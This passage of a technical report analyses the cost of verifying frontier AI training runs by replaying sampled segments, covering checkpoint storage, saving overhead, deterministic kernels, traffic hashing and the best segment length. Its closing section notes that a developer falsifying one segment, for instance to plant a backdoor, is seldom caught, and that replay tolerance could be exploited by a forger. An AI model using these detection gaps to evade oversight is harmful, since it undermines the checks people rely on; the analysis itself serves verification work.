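These figures apply once training has finished. During the 87 days of training, the checkpoints accumulate steadily, so on average half of them are in storage. Storing them during training costs as much as keeping the full set for 1.4 months, which is about 1% of the run's cost with 1,000-step segments and 6.4% with 150-step segments.

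The retention period thus matters as much as the number of checkpoints. With 1,000-step segments, the storage cost is less than 2% if the verifier draws its sample within a month of the end of training. It rises to about 9% if the verifier wants the option to return a year later, perhaps because a former employee has reported something. These figures are proportional to the assumed storage price, so they would halve at 10 dollars per TB-month. Keeping a second copy of everything in case disks fail would double them.

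Storage's share of the cost also depends on what fraction of the model's parameters are active. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the factor-of-6 rule, this took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $13.5 million at the example run's speed and price. A checkpoint at 10 bytes per parameter would be 16 TB. Keeping a thousand of them would cost $320,000 a month, or 2.4% of the cost of the run. This is more than three times the share in the example because, although DeepSeek's checkpoints are smaller than the example's, its run is cheaper by a larger factor.

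If the number of segments stays the same, storage costs less relative to compute in larger runs. Epoch AI assumes that compute grows with the square of model size, while memory grows in proportion to model size. A run with ten times the compute would then have checkpoints about three times as large, so each would cost about a third as much to store relative to compute. But if the verifier keeps the computation per segment fixed, the number of segments grows tenfold, and the total storage cost relative to compute is about three times that of the smaller run.

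### The volume of training data

The prover must also keep the training data, in which each token is stored as a number. DeepSeek-V4 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, too many for a 2-byte number, so 4 bytes per token is a convenient size. The example run's 50 trillion tokens then take up 200 TB, about as much as seven checkpoints. This is 0.7% of the total checkpoint storage with 1,000-step segments and 0.1% with 150-step segments. Storing the tokens costs 4,000 dollars a month.

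Images and video take up far more space per token than text. If the training data averaged 560 bytes per token, it would take up as much space as the 28 PB of checkpoints. Suppose a 500 KB image file becomes 1,000 tokens, or 500 bytes per token. If a tenth of the example run's tokens came from such images, the files would take up 2.5 PB. If that tenth came instead from one-hour, 2 GB videos that each became a million tokens, the files would take up 10 PB, more than a third of the checkpoint total. These file sizes are only illustrative, but they show that a prover training on video can't ignore data storage.

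Storing processed images instead of the image files may not save space. Many models pass an image through an encoder, a smaller network that turns it into vectors. If the encoder's weights don't change, the prover could save its output and discard the images. But a vector of 7,168 numbers, the width of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, takes 14 KB at 2 bytes per number, much more than the 500 bytes per token in the image example. The method also stops working once the encoder starts to train. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the encoder was fixed until near the end of the main training run.

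Some training software alters data as it prepares each batch. It may crop images at random, or rearrange text so that the model learns to fill in a missing middle, as DeepSeek-V4's software does. The prover can store each finished batch, or keep the original data with the code and random seeds needed to recreate it. Finished text batches are small, and storing them leaves less room for error. If a run uses the same images many times with different crops, storing every version could multiply the data volume, so recreating the batches from seeds is better.

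The prover can rely on seeds only if the data preparation is repeatable. It must keep the same software versions, because a different image decoder, for example, may produce slightly different pixels. If several machines prepare data in parallel, the prover must also record the order in which their results arrived. If it has to delete some of the data during the retention period, for instance because a licence ends, the verifier can no longer replay the affected segments.

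### Ways to store less

Short segments make storage savings worth looking for. The table compares three ways to store the example run when it is divided into 150-step segments and the verifier replays 300 of them.

| Method | Volume once training ends | Storage cost per month, as share of the run | Extra compute for the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every checkpoint | 187 PB | 4.5% | None |
| Hold ten draws during training and delete what the verifier did not draw | 17 PB | 0.4%, until the replays are finished | None |
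| Keep every tenth state and only hashes of the others | 19 PB | 0.45% | About 20% of the run |

Once the verifier has drawn its sample, the prover can delete every checkpoint except those at the two ends of each drawn segment. With 300 draws, it keeps at most 600 of the 6,667 checkpoints. The prover can start deleting sooner if the verifier spreads its draws over the run. For example, in each of ten periods, the prover could commit to about 667 checkpoints, the verifier could draw 30 segments, and the prover could delete the checkpoints it no longer needs before the next period ends. Storage would then peak at about 34 PB, less than a fifth of the full set, and the total storage cost during training would fall from 6.4% of the cost of the run to about 1.2%.

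Nguyen and colleagues propose deleting checkpoints after each pass through the data, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their small experiments. But a large language model may train on its text only about once. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, for example, trained on 33 trillion tokens from a collection of more than 32 trillion. For such runs, segments would have to be drawn on a schedule based on steps or dates.

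The verifier must be involved from the start of training, and it cannot later choose to replay a segment that the prover has deleted. Before each deletion, it must also finish any test that needs every checkpoint, such as the loss tests of Choi and colleagues. A prover can tell when the planned draws have run out, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing every segment independently with the same probability. At 4.5% per segment, the verifier draws 300 segments on average, and the prover cannot use the draws in one period to predict those in the next. If the prover has falsified 67 segments, 1% of the total, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.955⁶⁷, or about 95%. However, the replay budget is less predictable, since the number of draws will usually fall between about 265 and 335.

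The hashes of deleted checkpoints should stay on record. They take up almost no storage and let the verifier check that each segment begins exactly where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol lacks this check, so a prover could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another.

**Compressing differences.** The prover can save space by storing one checkpoint in full and only the changes for the next, provided the two are nearly identical. The weights change gradually, but the optimizer's averages carry over little from one checkpoint to the next. At every step, DeepSeek-V4's version of Adam multiplies the old average of the gradient by 0.9 and the old average of the squared gradient by 0.95. After 150 steps, even the slower of the two retains less than 0.05% of its earlier content. Muon's average also uses 0.95. Adam's two averages make up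 two thirds of a checkpoint without working weights, so that share of the checkpoint is almost entirely new.

Exact compression can therefore save only a modest amount of storage. If a third of the bits in each full-precision weight are predictable from the previous checkpoint, the prover saves 1.3 of the 12 bytes per parameter. Compressing the weights this way and leaving out the working weights reduces the total from 187 PB to about 142 PB. Restoring a checkpoint would then require the last full copy and every set of changes since, so one damaged file could make several checkpoints unusable. Rounding the changes would save more, but the restored checkpoint would no longer match its hash.

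**Keeping hashes and regenerating states.** The prover can commit to a checkpoint without keeping it. Suppose it hands over a hash every 150 steps but stores the full state only every 1,500. Storage falls by 90%, to 667 checkpoints. When the verifier asks for a segment, the prover loads the last stored state before it and trains forward again to the segment's start. The segment may be any of the ten that follow a stored state, so the prover has to run between zero and nine segments first, or 4.5 on average. Three hundred requests then take

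300 × 4.5 × 150 = 202,500 steps,

which is about 20% of the run and costs 17 million dollars. Some requests fall after the same stored state and can share work, which reduces the total to about 18%. On the original cluster, 202,500 steps take about 18 days.

Regeneration saves storage worth 4% of the run's cost per month, so it takes five months of full storage to recover a regeneration cost of 20%. The build-up during training is equivalent to 1.4 of these months, so regeneration saves money overall only if the retention period extends more than about three and a half months beyond the end of training. The expected cost of regeneration is lower if the verifier inspects only some runs. If it picks one run in five, the expected cost falls to 4%, which the prover recovers before training ends.

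Instead, the verifier itself could replay from the stored state, as in the AFTUNE system. The total compute would be the same, 20% to reach the segments and 4.5% to run them. When the prover does the regeneration, the 20% runs on the prover's own machines rather than the trusted cluster. This is safe because the prover has already committed to the hash.

But the regenerated state must match the hash exactly, so the prover needs deterministic training software and has to keep compatible chips and software for the whole retention period. DeepSeek-V4 describes deterministic software for training at this scale, so the requirement is demanding but not unrealistic. A prover without such software is better off with rolling deletion.

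### What developers store anyway

The storage cost of verification is only what it adds to the checkpoints that developers already save in case hardware fails. Epoch AI models how often developers should save. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means losing more work at each failure. The best interval is

t = √(2c ÷ gλ),

where c is the time needed to save a checkpoint, g the number of chips and λ the failure rate per chip. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,384 chips, the model recommends saving every four minutes.

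The example run has 20,000 chips, so at Epoch AI's rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a chip fails every two and a half hours on average. Saving a 28 TB checkpoint takes 14 seconds at 2 TB per second, the speed of Meta's storage. The best interval between checkpoints is then about eight minutes, or 67 steps. By this estimate, a developer would already save checkpoints more than twice as often as a verifier with 150-step segments requires.

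The developer does not have to keep these copies, because recovery requires only the latest good state and a new checkpoint can overwrite an old one. About 15,000 saves over the run would write more than 400 PB in total, but the developer could manage with one or two checkpoints on disk at any time. The copies may not even reach a disk, since Epoch AI describes a method, similar to one Google DeepMind used for Gemini, in which chips hold copies of one another's state in memory. One copy of the example run's state takes up only 1.4 GB of each chip's 80 GB.

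Epoch AI expects some checkpoints to go to permanent storage during maintenance, which took place roughly once a day in Meta's run. At that rate, the example run would produce about 87 such checkpoints. If the developer kept all of them and they fell on segment boundaries, a verifier with 1,000-step segments would need to store only 913 more, which would cost 0.61% of the run's cost per month instead of 0.67%. Jia and colleagues make the more generous assumption that the developer already keeps one checkpoint per pass through the data. This is reasonable for their image classifiers, which made 200 passes, but a language model that sees its text once would have only one checkpoint to deduct. Checkpoints that contain only weights, which a developer might keep to compare versions of the model, do not reduce the cost because a replay cannot start without the optimizer state.

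## Measuring how much the training run itself slows down

Logging and reproducibility cost money at every step, because the prover must be ready to have any segment checked, while replay costs money only for the segments that the verifier draws. Each 1% of slowdown in the example run costs $830,000 and delays the finished model by 21 hours. With 150-step segments, 300 replays re-run 4.5% of the training and cost $3.75 million. A 5% slowdown costs $4.2 million, more than all the replays.

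### Pausing to write checkpoints

With 150-step segments, the example run produces a 28 TB checkpoint every 1,125 seconds. Writing it evenly over that time takes only 25 GB per second, or 1.2 MB per second for each chip. But a checkpoint has to show every weight as it stood after the same step, so the simplest software stops training, writes the whole checkpoint and then continues. The loss is

pause share = checkpoint size ÷ (write speed × duration of a segment).

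If the storage system accepts 1 TB per second, each pause lasts 28 seconds.

| Steps per segment | Duration of a segment | Average write speed | Loss from pauses at 1 TB/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,500 s | 3.7 GB/s | 0.37% | $0.3 million |
| 150 | 1,125 s | 25 GB/s | 2.5% | $2.1 million |
| 100 | 750 s | 37 GB/s | 3.7% | $3.1 million |

With 150-step segments, the pauses add up to 52 hours over the run. Storage twice as fast would halve that time, but the prover would be paying for equipment that is idle about 99% of the time.

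Verification may not cause all of this loss. The developer of the example run would want to save its state about every 67 steps anyway, in case a chip fails. If it saved every 75 steps, every second save would fall on a segment boundary, and the verifier could use it without an extra pause in training. The prover would only have to move those copies to lasting storage, which it can do while training continues. The 2.5% loss therefore applies to a prover that pauses training just for the verifier and writes straight to storage.

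### Saving in the background

Most of the pause is avoidable. Each chip can copy its share of the training state into its server's ordinary memory and resume training while the server writes the copy to storage. In the example run, each chip's share is 1.4 GB. Assuming a chip can send 20 GB per second to the server, the copy takes 0.07 seconds. The server then has almost the whole 1,125 seconds to write it to storage.

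In practice, background saving still slows training. Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CHECKMATE*, attribute this to copying, which competes with training for the chip's resources, and to the server, which must finish writing one checkpoint before it can start on the next, or its memory fills up. They measured both effects on a model with 1.3 billion parameters that took 1.77 seconds per step on four machines. When they saved after every step, training with full pauses was 9.5 times slower than without checkpoints. Background saving was still 8.45 times slower, and dividing the checkpoint among the four machines reduced the slowdown to 3.5 times.

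Verifiers don't need a full checkpoint after every step, and saving less often quickly reduces the slowdown. In a comparison over several models, PyTorch's standard method for saving in the background slowed training by 5% on average when it saved every 20 steps, so each save added about as much time as one training step. If each save added the same time, a prover saving once per 150-step segment would train 0.7% slower, which would cost about $560,000 in the example run. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that saving after every step would lengthen each training step for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by 28%. With one save per 150 steps, the average slowdown would be 0.2%.

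The 0.7% could be too high for a frontier run, because the example's steps are longer than those in the test and its state is spread over far more chips, so each save should take a smaller fraction of a step. It could also be too low, because the test sent the checkpoints to a file system that discards whatever it receives, so the measurements leave out any delay from real disks.

### Rebuilding checkpoints from gradients

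Checkmate, built by Bhardwaj and colleagues, saves the training state without involving the chips that run the training. It relies on the way large runs split each batch among several groups of chips, each holding a copy of the model. At the end of each step, the groups combine their gradients over the network so that every copy makes the same update. Anyone who has the previous training state and the combined gradient can compute the next state without running the model.

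Checkmate does this in four stages:

1. The training software marks each piece of the combined gradient once as it leaves a chip. The marks matter because the chips pass the same pieces around many times.
2. The network switch sends every marked piece to its normal destination and also to a separate group of ordinary servers without AI chips.
3. These servers reassemble the pieces and match them to the layers of the model.
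4. They run the optimizer on their own copy of the weights and running averages, which brings the copy up to date.

A single lost piece of data would make every later checkpoint wrong, so Checkmate uses a network feature that makes the sender wait when a receiver falls behind, rather than dropping data.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Checkmate on twelve machines with Nvidia A100 chips and up to four extra servers. They trained nine models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Checkmate saved the state after every step, and training ran as fast as it did with no checkpoints. Training was slower by a factor of 1.3 to 6.5 with systems that saved equally often from the chips themselves.

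Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on about 16,000 chips, would have needed 256 extra switch ports with their cables and network cards, less than 0.8% of the cluster's network equipment. It would also have needed about 128 extra servers for the 54 days of training, or 166,000 server-hours. The example run has five times as many parameters but longer steps. Scaling for both gives about 390 servers, or 800,000 server-hours. At an assumed $2 per server-hour, the servers would cost $1.6 million, or 1.9% of the run's cost. That is less than full pauses would cost with 150-step segments, but about three times the estimated cost of background saving.

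Checkmate would also need changes to suit this kind of run. It leaves to future work a common arrangement in which the chips divide a single training state among themselves and exchange updated weights instead of complete gradients. The servers would then have to calculate the gradients from the changes in the weights. For Adam, that equation has two solutions, so the chips would need to send extra information to identify the right one. Checkmate also assumes that the optimizer updates each parameter independently, but Muon computes its update from a whole matrix of weights, so the servers could not divide the work as freely.

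Verification requires a closer match between copies than recovery does. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no difference up to the eighth decimal place between the servers' copy and the chips' copy, which is ample for restarting a run. But neighbouring 4-byte values near 0.02 are about 0.000000002 apart, so two weights can agree to eight decimal places and still have different hashes. If the prover commits to the servers' copy and continues training from the chips' copy, the replay may start from a slightly different state than the original training did.

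Checkmate would be most useful to a verifier that wants a commitment for every step. The example run would produce 3.7 TB of checkpoints per second, which is too much to keep, but the servers could hash every state and store only a few of the states themselves.

### Hashing and recording traffic

Hashing a checkpoint takes little time if the prover divides the work among several machines. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for settling disputes over outsourced training, reports that an Apple M3 computer took about 15 seconds to hash the weights and Adam state of a model with 8 billion parameters. At 12 bytes per parameter, that is 6.4 GB per second. One such machine would need 73 minutes to hash a checkpoint of the example run, so four could keep up with 150-step segments. If the cluster has eight chips per server, each of its 2,500 servers holds 11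 GB of the checkpoint and could hash it in under two seconds. The servers can hash the copy in their own memory while the chips continue training, and then combine the results into one Merkle tree. Even if training stopped for the hashing, the run would lose only 0.16% of its time. Hashing the training data takes even less work, because the run reads only 27 MB of tokens per second.

A verifier may also want its own record of network traffic, such as the hashes proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, so it does not depend entirely on the prover's files. The slowdown from recording depends mainly on where the recording devices are placed.

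| Traffic in the example run | Approximate volume |
|---|---|
| Training tokens entering the cluster | 27 MB/s |
| Checkpoints leaving it, with 150-step segments | 25 GB/s |
| One copy of the combined gradients | 0.5 TB/s |
| All gradient traffic between chips | 20 TB/s |
| Tokens' vectors travelling between experts | up to 140 TB/s |

The gradient figures assume 2 bytes per gradient value, 20 copies of the model, and chips in each group that pass pieces of the gradient around a ring. The last row uses the dimensions of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. It is an upper limit because some experts sit on the same chip or in the same server.

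Four or five machines as fast as the one in Arun and colleagues' test could hash all the traffic that crosses the edge of the cluster. Hashing the gradient traffic alone inside the cluster would take about 3,200 of them. Purpose-built hardware would hash faster, but the verifier would still have to place devices on thousands of cables. A device that inspects each message before passing it on would slow training, because the chips wait for each other's gradients at every step. A passive splitter, which diverts part of the light in a fibre, does not delay the traffic.

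User traffic is much easier to record than training traffic. A cluster of the same speed serving users could process at most 20 million tokens per second, which is 80 MB of text per second. The verifier can read this text directly, but it can check a fragment of a gradient only by recomputing it, because the fragment can't be interpreted without the rest of the step. A few hundred chips can also serve users while exchanging little data with the rest of the data centre, so the verifier can record just the traffic that enters and leaves that group. A training run exchanges gradients across the whole cluster, so the verifier must either treat all 20,000 chips as one group or use recording devices that can handle the cluster's internal traffic.

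For a single large cluster, monitoring at the wide boundary clearly takes fewer resources. The verifier can see which data entered and which checkpoints left, and use replay to test what happened in between. If the verifier also wants evidence from inside the cluster, it can record traffic on randomly chosen cables at random times, or hash the single copy of the gradients that a system like Checkmate extracts, which is about a fortieth of the total gradient traffic. In a test by Bhardwaj and colleagues with only four training machines, training traffic kept its full speed even when the switch copied marked data to sixteen extra ports.

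### Why the same computation can give different results

The other possible slowdown comes from making the run reproducible, which means controlling the order in which chips add and round numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example of the effect of order. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

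A chip multiplying large matrices adds up millions of lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change for two reasons. First, some kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip) use atomic adds, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order then depends on when each core finishes, which can change from one run to the next. Second, many kernels always add in the same order under the same conditions, but use a different order for another batch size, chip model or software version.

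Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, points out that the forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic adds, and that avoiding them barely slows most operations. The main exception in language models is the backward pass of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. One widely used version avoids atomic adds by recomputing some results, which adds 40% to the FLOP of that operation. If the backward pass of attention took a tenth of the training time and slowed in proportion to the extra FLOP, the run would take 4% longer.

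Configuration is also easier to control in ordinary training on a fixed dataset than in serving users, where the batch size changes with the number of requests. A training run has a planned batch at every step, which the prover records anyway. Exact replay therefore requires kernels without atomic adds and a trusted cluster that adds in the recorded order, but not kernels that give the same result for every batch size. Reinforcement learning often needs those kernels too, because the software groups text differently when generating it than when training on it.

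### Recording or fixing the order of additions

Before large developers described deterministic training at scale, researchers looked for ways to compare runs on different chips. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, showed that standard settings did not make such runs match. They trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same data order, random seed and software, with its deterministic options switched on. The resulting models had accuracies from 89.9% to 90.7%.

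Their solution was to compute in a higher precision than the result needs and then round to the lower one. Rounding usually removes the small discrepancies, but sometimes two nearly equal values lie on either side of a rounding boundary. In one of their examples, two sums near 23.38 differ only in the last bit of the 4-byte format, yet round to different 2-byte values. The trainer therefore keeps a log of which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log. To save space, the trainer omits decisions that are unlikely to be in doubt.

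Srivastava and colleagues used this method to reproduce training exactly across the three GPU types, for a 23-million-parameter image model and the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. This let the two sides compare hashes instead of weights. Saving the weights at every step, as proof-of-learning would require for the smallest possible error, would have taken more than 140 times as much storage. The method was also much faster than cryptographic proofs of correct training, which at the time took 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs to a small image model.

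This method would be a poor fit for the example run. Developers train large models in low precision because AI chips do that arithmetic many times faster, and the method gives up much of that gain. The log would also be huge, since the prover must keep it for every step until the verifier has drawn its sample. Again with DeepSeek-V4's dimensions, logging one bit for each value in ten vectors per layer would take about 0.55 MB per token and 27,000 PB for the run, nearly 150 times as much as the checkpoints. Even if the prover could leave out 99% of the entries and needed no space to mark which ones remained, the log would be larger than the checkpoints.

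Fixing the order of additions makes the log unnecessary. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library whose operations add numbers in the same order on every type of hardware. It covers the operations that Llama models need. Large matrix multiplications took less than 30% longer than with standard software, and training a Llama model with a billion parameters on one A100 took about 60% longer. At 60%, the example run would take 139 days instead of 87 and cost another $50 million. The overhead might be lower for a frontier model, which spends more of its time on large multiplications. But the test used a single chip, so it did not measure the slowdown from adding gradients in a fixed order across thousands of chips.

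The library is one half of Verde. In the other half, a client gives the same training job to at least two providers, and a referee steps in if their results differ. The providers compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first segment in which they disagree. They run that segment again with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step. They then find the first operation in that step with different results, and the referee recomputes only that operation. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers re-run less than 6% of the training.

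Running the whole job twice costs far more than sampled replay, but the search would be useful after a failed replay. If the verifier's result for a 150-step segment does not match the prover's hash, both sides could rerun the segment and hash the state after every step, which would cost each side $12,500. Comparing the hashes would show the first step where the two runs diverged and make it easier to tell a forged record from a broken chip, but only if honest runs match exactly.

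### Recording the configuration instead

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a method with less overhead, which leaves the standard kernels unchanged and records the conditions that determine their order of additions. Its experiments cover inference (running a finished model), not training.

He repeatedly ran several families of open models on Nvidia chips, without special settings for determinism. The results were identical to the last bit whenever he kept five things the same: the chip model, the software versions, the number format of the weights, the way the model was divided among chips, and the batch size. Different cards of the same chip model also gave matching results. Some models compressed to integer weights were exceptions, and he traced their variation to atomic adds in particular kernels. When he switched one of these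 models to a kernel without atomic adds, its results became repeatable.

Four of these conditions rarely change, so the only new record is the batch size, one integer for each pass through the model. The slowdown is practically zero. The approach may also help the verifier detect items that a prover secretly adds to a batch, because the extra items may change the order of additions and leave a trace in the rounding of the declared results. Kernels that give the same result for every batch size remove this trace.

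Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests on a model with 4 billion parameters, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values of an attention block. This could let a verifier work without the prover's chips, but only for inference. One step of the example run takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That would take about 14 months on one current server processor, based on Cankaya's figures for such a processor and his minimum tenfold allowance for the imitation.

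It is uncertain how much of this carries over to training. The forward pass is the same kind of computation, and fixed batches make the record simpler. The backward pass and the summing of gradients across chips are harder, and Cankaya notes that atomic adds can enter there at several levels. FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, has atomic adds in its backward pass, along with an option that makes the cores take turns. A prover that used such options could record its configuration in the same way, and only the operations that had to change would add to the slowdown.

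### Where the low overhead figures come from

People who argue that the overhead of determinism is acceptable often cite two claims: about 5% at Thinking Machines Lab and "minimal" at DeepSeek. Both claims have a real source, but neither measures the overhead that replay would add.

The 5% figure comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, which announces a model with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The company wanted its training and text-generation software to produce identical numbers, which it found useful for stability and for tracing faults. It reports an end-to-end overhead of less than 5% for kernels whose results do not depend on batch size. For a while the new kernels were faster than the old ones because they came with faster communication between chips. The announcement does not describe how the company measured the overhead or mention replaying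 part of the training on another cluster.

According to Cankaya's summary, the DeepSeek-V4 technical report claims minimal overhead for its set of deterministic kernels and negligible overhead for making generated text independent of batch size. Neither phrase gives a percentage. This evidence still matters because DeepSeek's larger model has nearly as many parameters as the example model, and a large slowdown would have been expensive for the company.

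Other published figures are much higher. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34.35% for SGLang, a program for running language models, and 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. Cankaya reports that the same first version loses about 20% of throughput, so the 61.5% and 20% figures probably measure different things.

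| Work | What stays identical | What the figure covers | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arun and colleagues | Results on different types of chip | Training and running a 1-billion-parameter model | About 60% |
| LMSYS | Results for any batch size | Running models | 34.35% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Results for any batch size | End-to-end, in the company's own system | Under 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4, as Cankaya reports it | Results of repeated runs and for any batch size | A set of kernels | "Minimal" |
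| Cankaya | Results under a recorded configuration | Running models | Close to zero |

The high figures come mostly from providing properties that a replay on the same type of chip does not need. The low figures for production systems come from companies that tuned the software to their own hardware. A reasonable range for the example run's slowdown is therefore 0% to 5%, with the upper end costing $4.2 million. A prover with untuned software could easily have a larger slowdown.

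If determinism slows training by 5%, it uses more compute than it saves in replay. It would spare the verifier the 10 repeats and 20 calibration replays assumed earlier, but with 150-step segments these come to only 0.45% of the run. Its main benefit to verification is that requiring an exact match removes the tolerance a forger could exploit. The developer may also want determinism for other reasons. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a reinforcement learning run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, in which the trained model earned less reward over 100 steps when the training and generating software used different kernels. If a developer already uses deterministic software for such reasons, verification adds nothing to this slowdown.

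### Keeping the whole stack reproducible

A more serious objection, not reflected in the percentages, is that exact replay depends on every part of the training software: the framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, the developer's own kernels and the data preparation. A single unpredictable component can make the replay differ from the original run. For example, some compilers time several versions of an operation when a run starts and keep the fastest, so they may choose a different version during the replay. Much of the software also belongs to chip makers, and the developer cannot rewrite it. On this view, a prover has to freeze the whole stack or test it again after every change.

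AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to training on the company's chips, says that deterministic mode is off by default and is slower because it disables some optimized kernels. One setting makes the software warn instead of stop when an operation has no deterministic version. The guide calls one fully deterministic configuration "a correctness harness, not a training recipe", because it fits in memory only for short texts.

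Software updates can also change results unintentionally. When Cankaya moved from version 11.8 to 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software, the model's internal values changed by 1% to 5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100 chips he tested. A prover can check the release notes for likely changes, but it has to run a test to be sure.

vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) lists earlier projects that each solved part of the problem, such as making results independent of batch size, matching the kernels used in training and generation, or keeping results identical when the model is divided differently among chips. The last matters for replay if the trusted cluster is smaller than the original and has to divide the model differently.

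Still, the prover does not have to freeze its software for the whole run. It can switch versions at a segment boundary if it records the change and keeps the old version for replays. Testing a new version takes little compute, since running one 150-step segment twice and comparing the hashes costs $25,000 in the example run. The prover also has to handle hardware failures, which occur in about one segment in eight if a chip fails every two and a half hours. If it restarts the segment with the same arrangement of chips, the result should be identical. If it continues with fewer machines, the order of additions may change, and it has to record the new arrangement.

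The expensive part is the staff time needed to find out why two hashes differ and to repair or replace the component responsible. If this took 20 engineers a year at $500,000 each, the $10 million total would be 12% of the cost of the example run, more than any slowdown in the range above. Spread over ten runs of the same size, it would be 1.2% of each. The relative cost is therefore highest for developers that train few models or change their software often. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab show that a developer can build and maintain such a stack when it sees a benefit for itself, but not what it would cost to require one from every developer, including those whose fastest kernels rely on atomic adds.

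## Choosing the length of a segment

The prover and the verifier have to agree on a segment length before training starts, because the length determines how often the prover saves a checkpoint. The verifier samples about 300 segments whatever their length, so shorter segments reduce the compute needed for replay but require the prover to store more checkpoints. Longer segments also let small numerical differences between the original run and the replay build up over more steps.

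### The cheapest length

Suppose first that a replay matches the original run well enough at any length, so that only cost matters. Let s be the cost of storing one checkpoint for the retention period, as a share of the cost of the run. With n draws from M segments, replay costs n/M and storage costs sM:

cost = n/M + sM.

Adding one segment lowers the replay cost by about n/M² and raises the storage cost by s. The total is lowest where the two are equal, so

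best M = √(n/s), and lowest cost = 2√(ns).

In the example run, storing a checkpoint for a month costs 560 dollars, or 0.00067% of the cost of the run. For 300 draws, the total cost of checking is lowest when M is about 6,700, which makes each segment 150 steps long. That total is 9% of the cost of the run, with replay and storage costing about 3.7 million dollars each.

| Steps per segment | Segments | Replay | One month's storage | Total |
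|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 0.7% | 31% |
| 300 | 3,333 | 9% | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| 150 | 6,667 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 1.5% | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.3% | 67% | 68% |

Making segments half or twice the best length raises the total by only a quarter, so any length from 75 to 300 steps keeps it at or below about 11%. The parties therefore don't need a precise storage price. If storage turned out to be four times as expensive as they expected, they would pay a quarter more than if they had chosen the length using the actual price.

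The lowest cost rises with the square root of the retention period.

| Average time a checkpoint is in storage | Best length | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| A week (a quarter of a month) | 75 steps | 4.5% |
| One month | 150 steps | 9% |
| Three months | 260 steps | 16% |
| One year | 520 steps | 31% |

The first column is an average because the prover saves early checkpoints long before training ends. If it keeps every checkpoint until a month after the 87-day run ends, the average storage time is about 2.4 months, the best segment length is about 230 steps, and the cost is 14%. If it instead deletes checkpoints on a rolling basis, with ten rounds of draws during training, the average falls to about eight days, close to the value in the first row.

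### Other costs that depend on length

In dollars, the same optimum is

L = √(T × storage cost of one checkpoint ÷ (n × cost of one step)),

which for the example run is √(1,000,000 × 560 ÷ (300 × 83)), or about 150. This form makes it easier to add other costs. Any cost that the prover or verifier pays once per checkpoint belongs with storage and makes longer segments more attractive. Saving in the background slows training by roughly one step per checkpoint, or 83 dollars, which raises the best length to 160 steps and the total to 9.6%. A prover that stops training for 28 seconds at each save should use segments of about 190 steps and would pay 11%.

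The loss tests of Choi and colleagues, which need every checkpoint, have a larger effect on the best segment length. Loading one checkpoint occupies a cluster the size of the original for 86 seconds, which costs more than storing the checkpoint for a month. A verifier that runs these tests on the whole record would do best with segments of about 250 steps.

Overhead that occurs once per sampled segment does not change the optimal segment length. If each replay takes ten minutes to start, 300 replays add 50 hours on a cluster of the original size, or 2.4% of the run's chip-hours, whatever the segment length.

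The lowest total cost grows with the square root of checkpoint size, so shrinking checkpoints reduces it less than proportionally. Cutting the training state from 14 to 8 bytes per parameter reduces storage per checkpoint by 43%, but lowers the total only from 9% to 6.8% of the run. Under Epoch AI's assumption about model size, a run with ten times the compute has checkpoints about three times as large, and the lowest cost with 300 draws falls to about 5% of the run. But to catch the same absolute amount of falsified computation as in the smaller run, the verifier needs about 3,000 draws, which raises the lowest cost to 16%.

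### What short segments give up

The 95% guarantee applies to a prover that falsifies 1% of the segments. It offers little assurance against a prover that alters a single segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Nguyen and colleagues point out that the verifier catches such a prover only if it happens to draw that segment. In their experiments, the chance of drawing it was between 1.5% and 12%.

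Whatever the segment length, the chance of replaying a given step equals the share of the run that is replayed. With a fixed number of draws, that chance falls as segments get shorter. In the example run, 300 draws give a 30% chance with 1,000-step segments and a 4.5% chance with 150-step segments. To get a 30% chance with 150-step segments, a verifier would need 2,000 draws and would again replay 30% of the run. Shorter segments are therefore a real saving for a verifier concerned about large amounts of false or missing training, but they reduce coverage for one concerned about a small change in one place.

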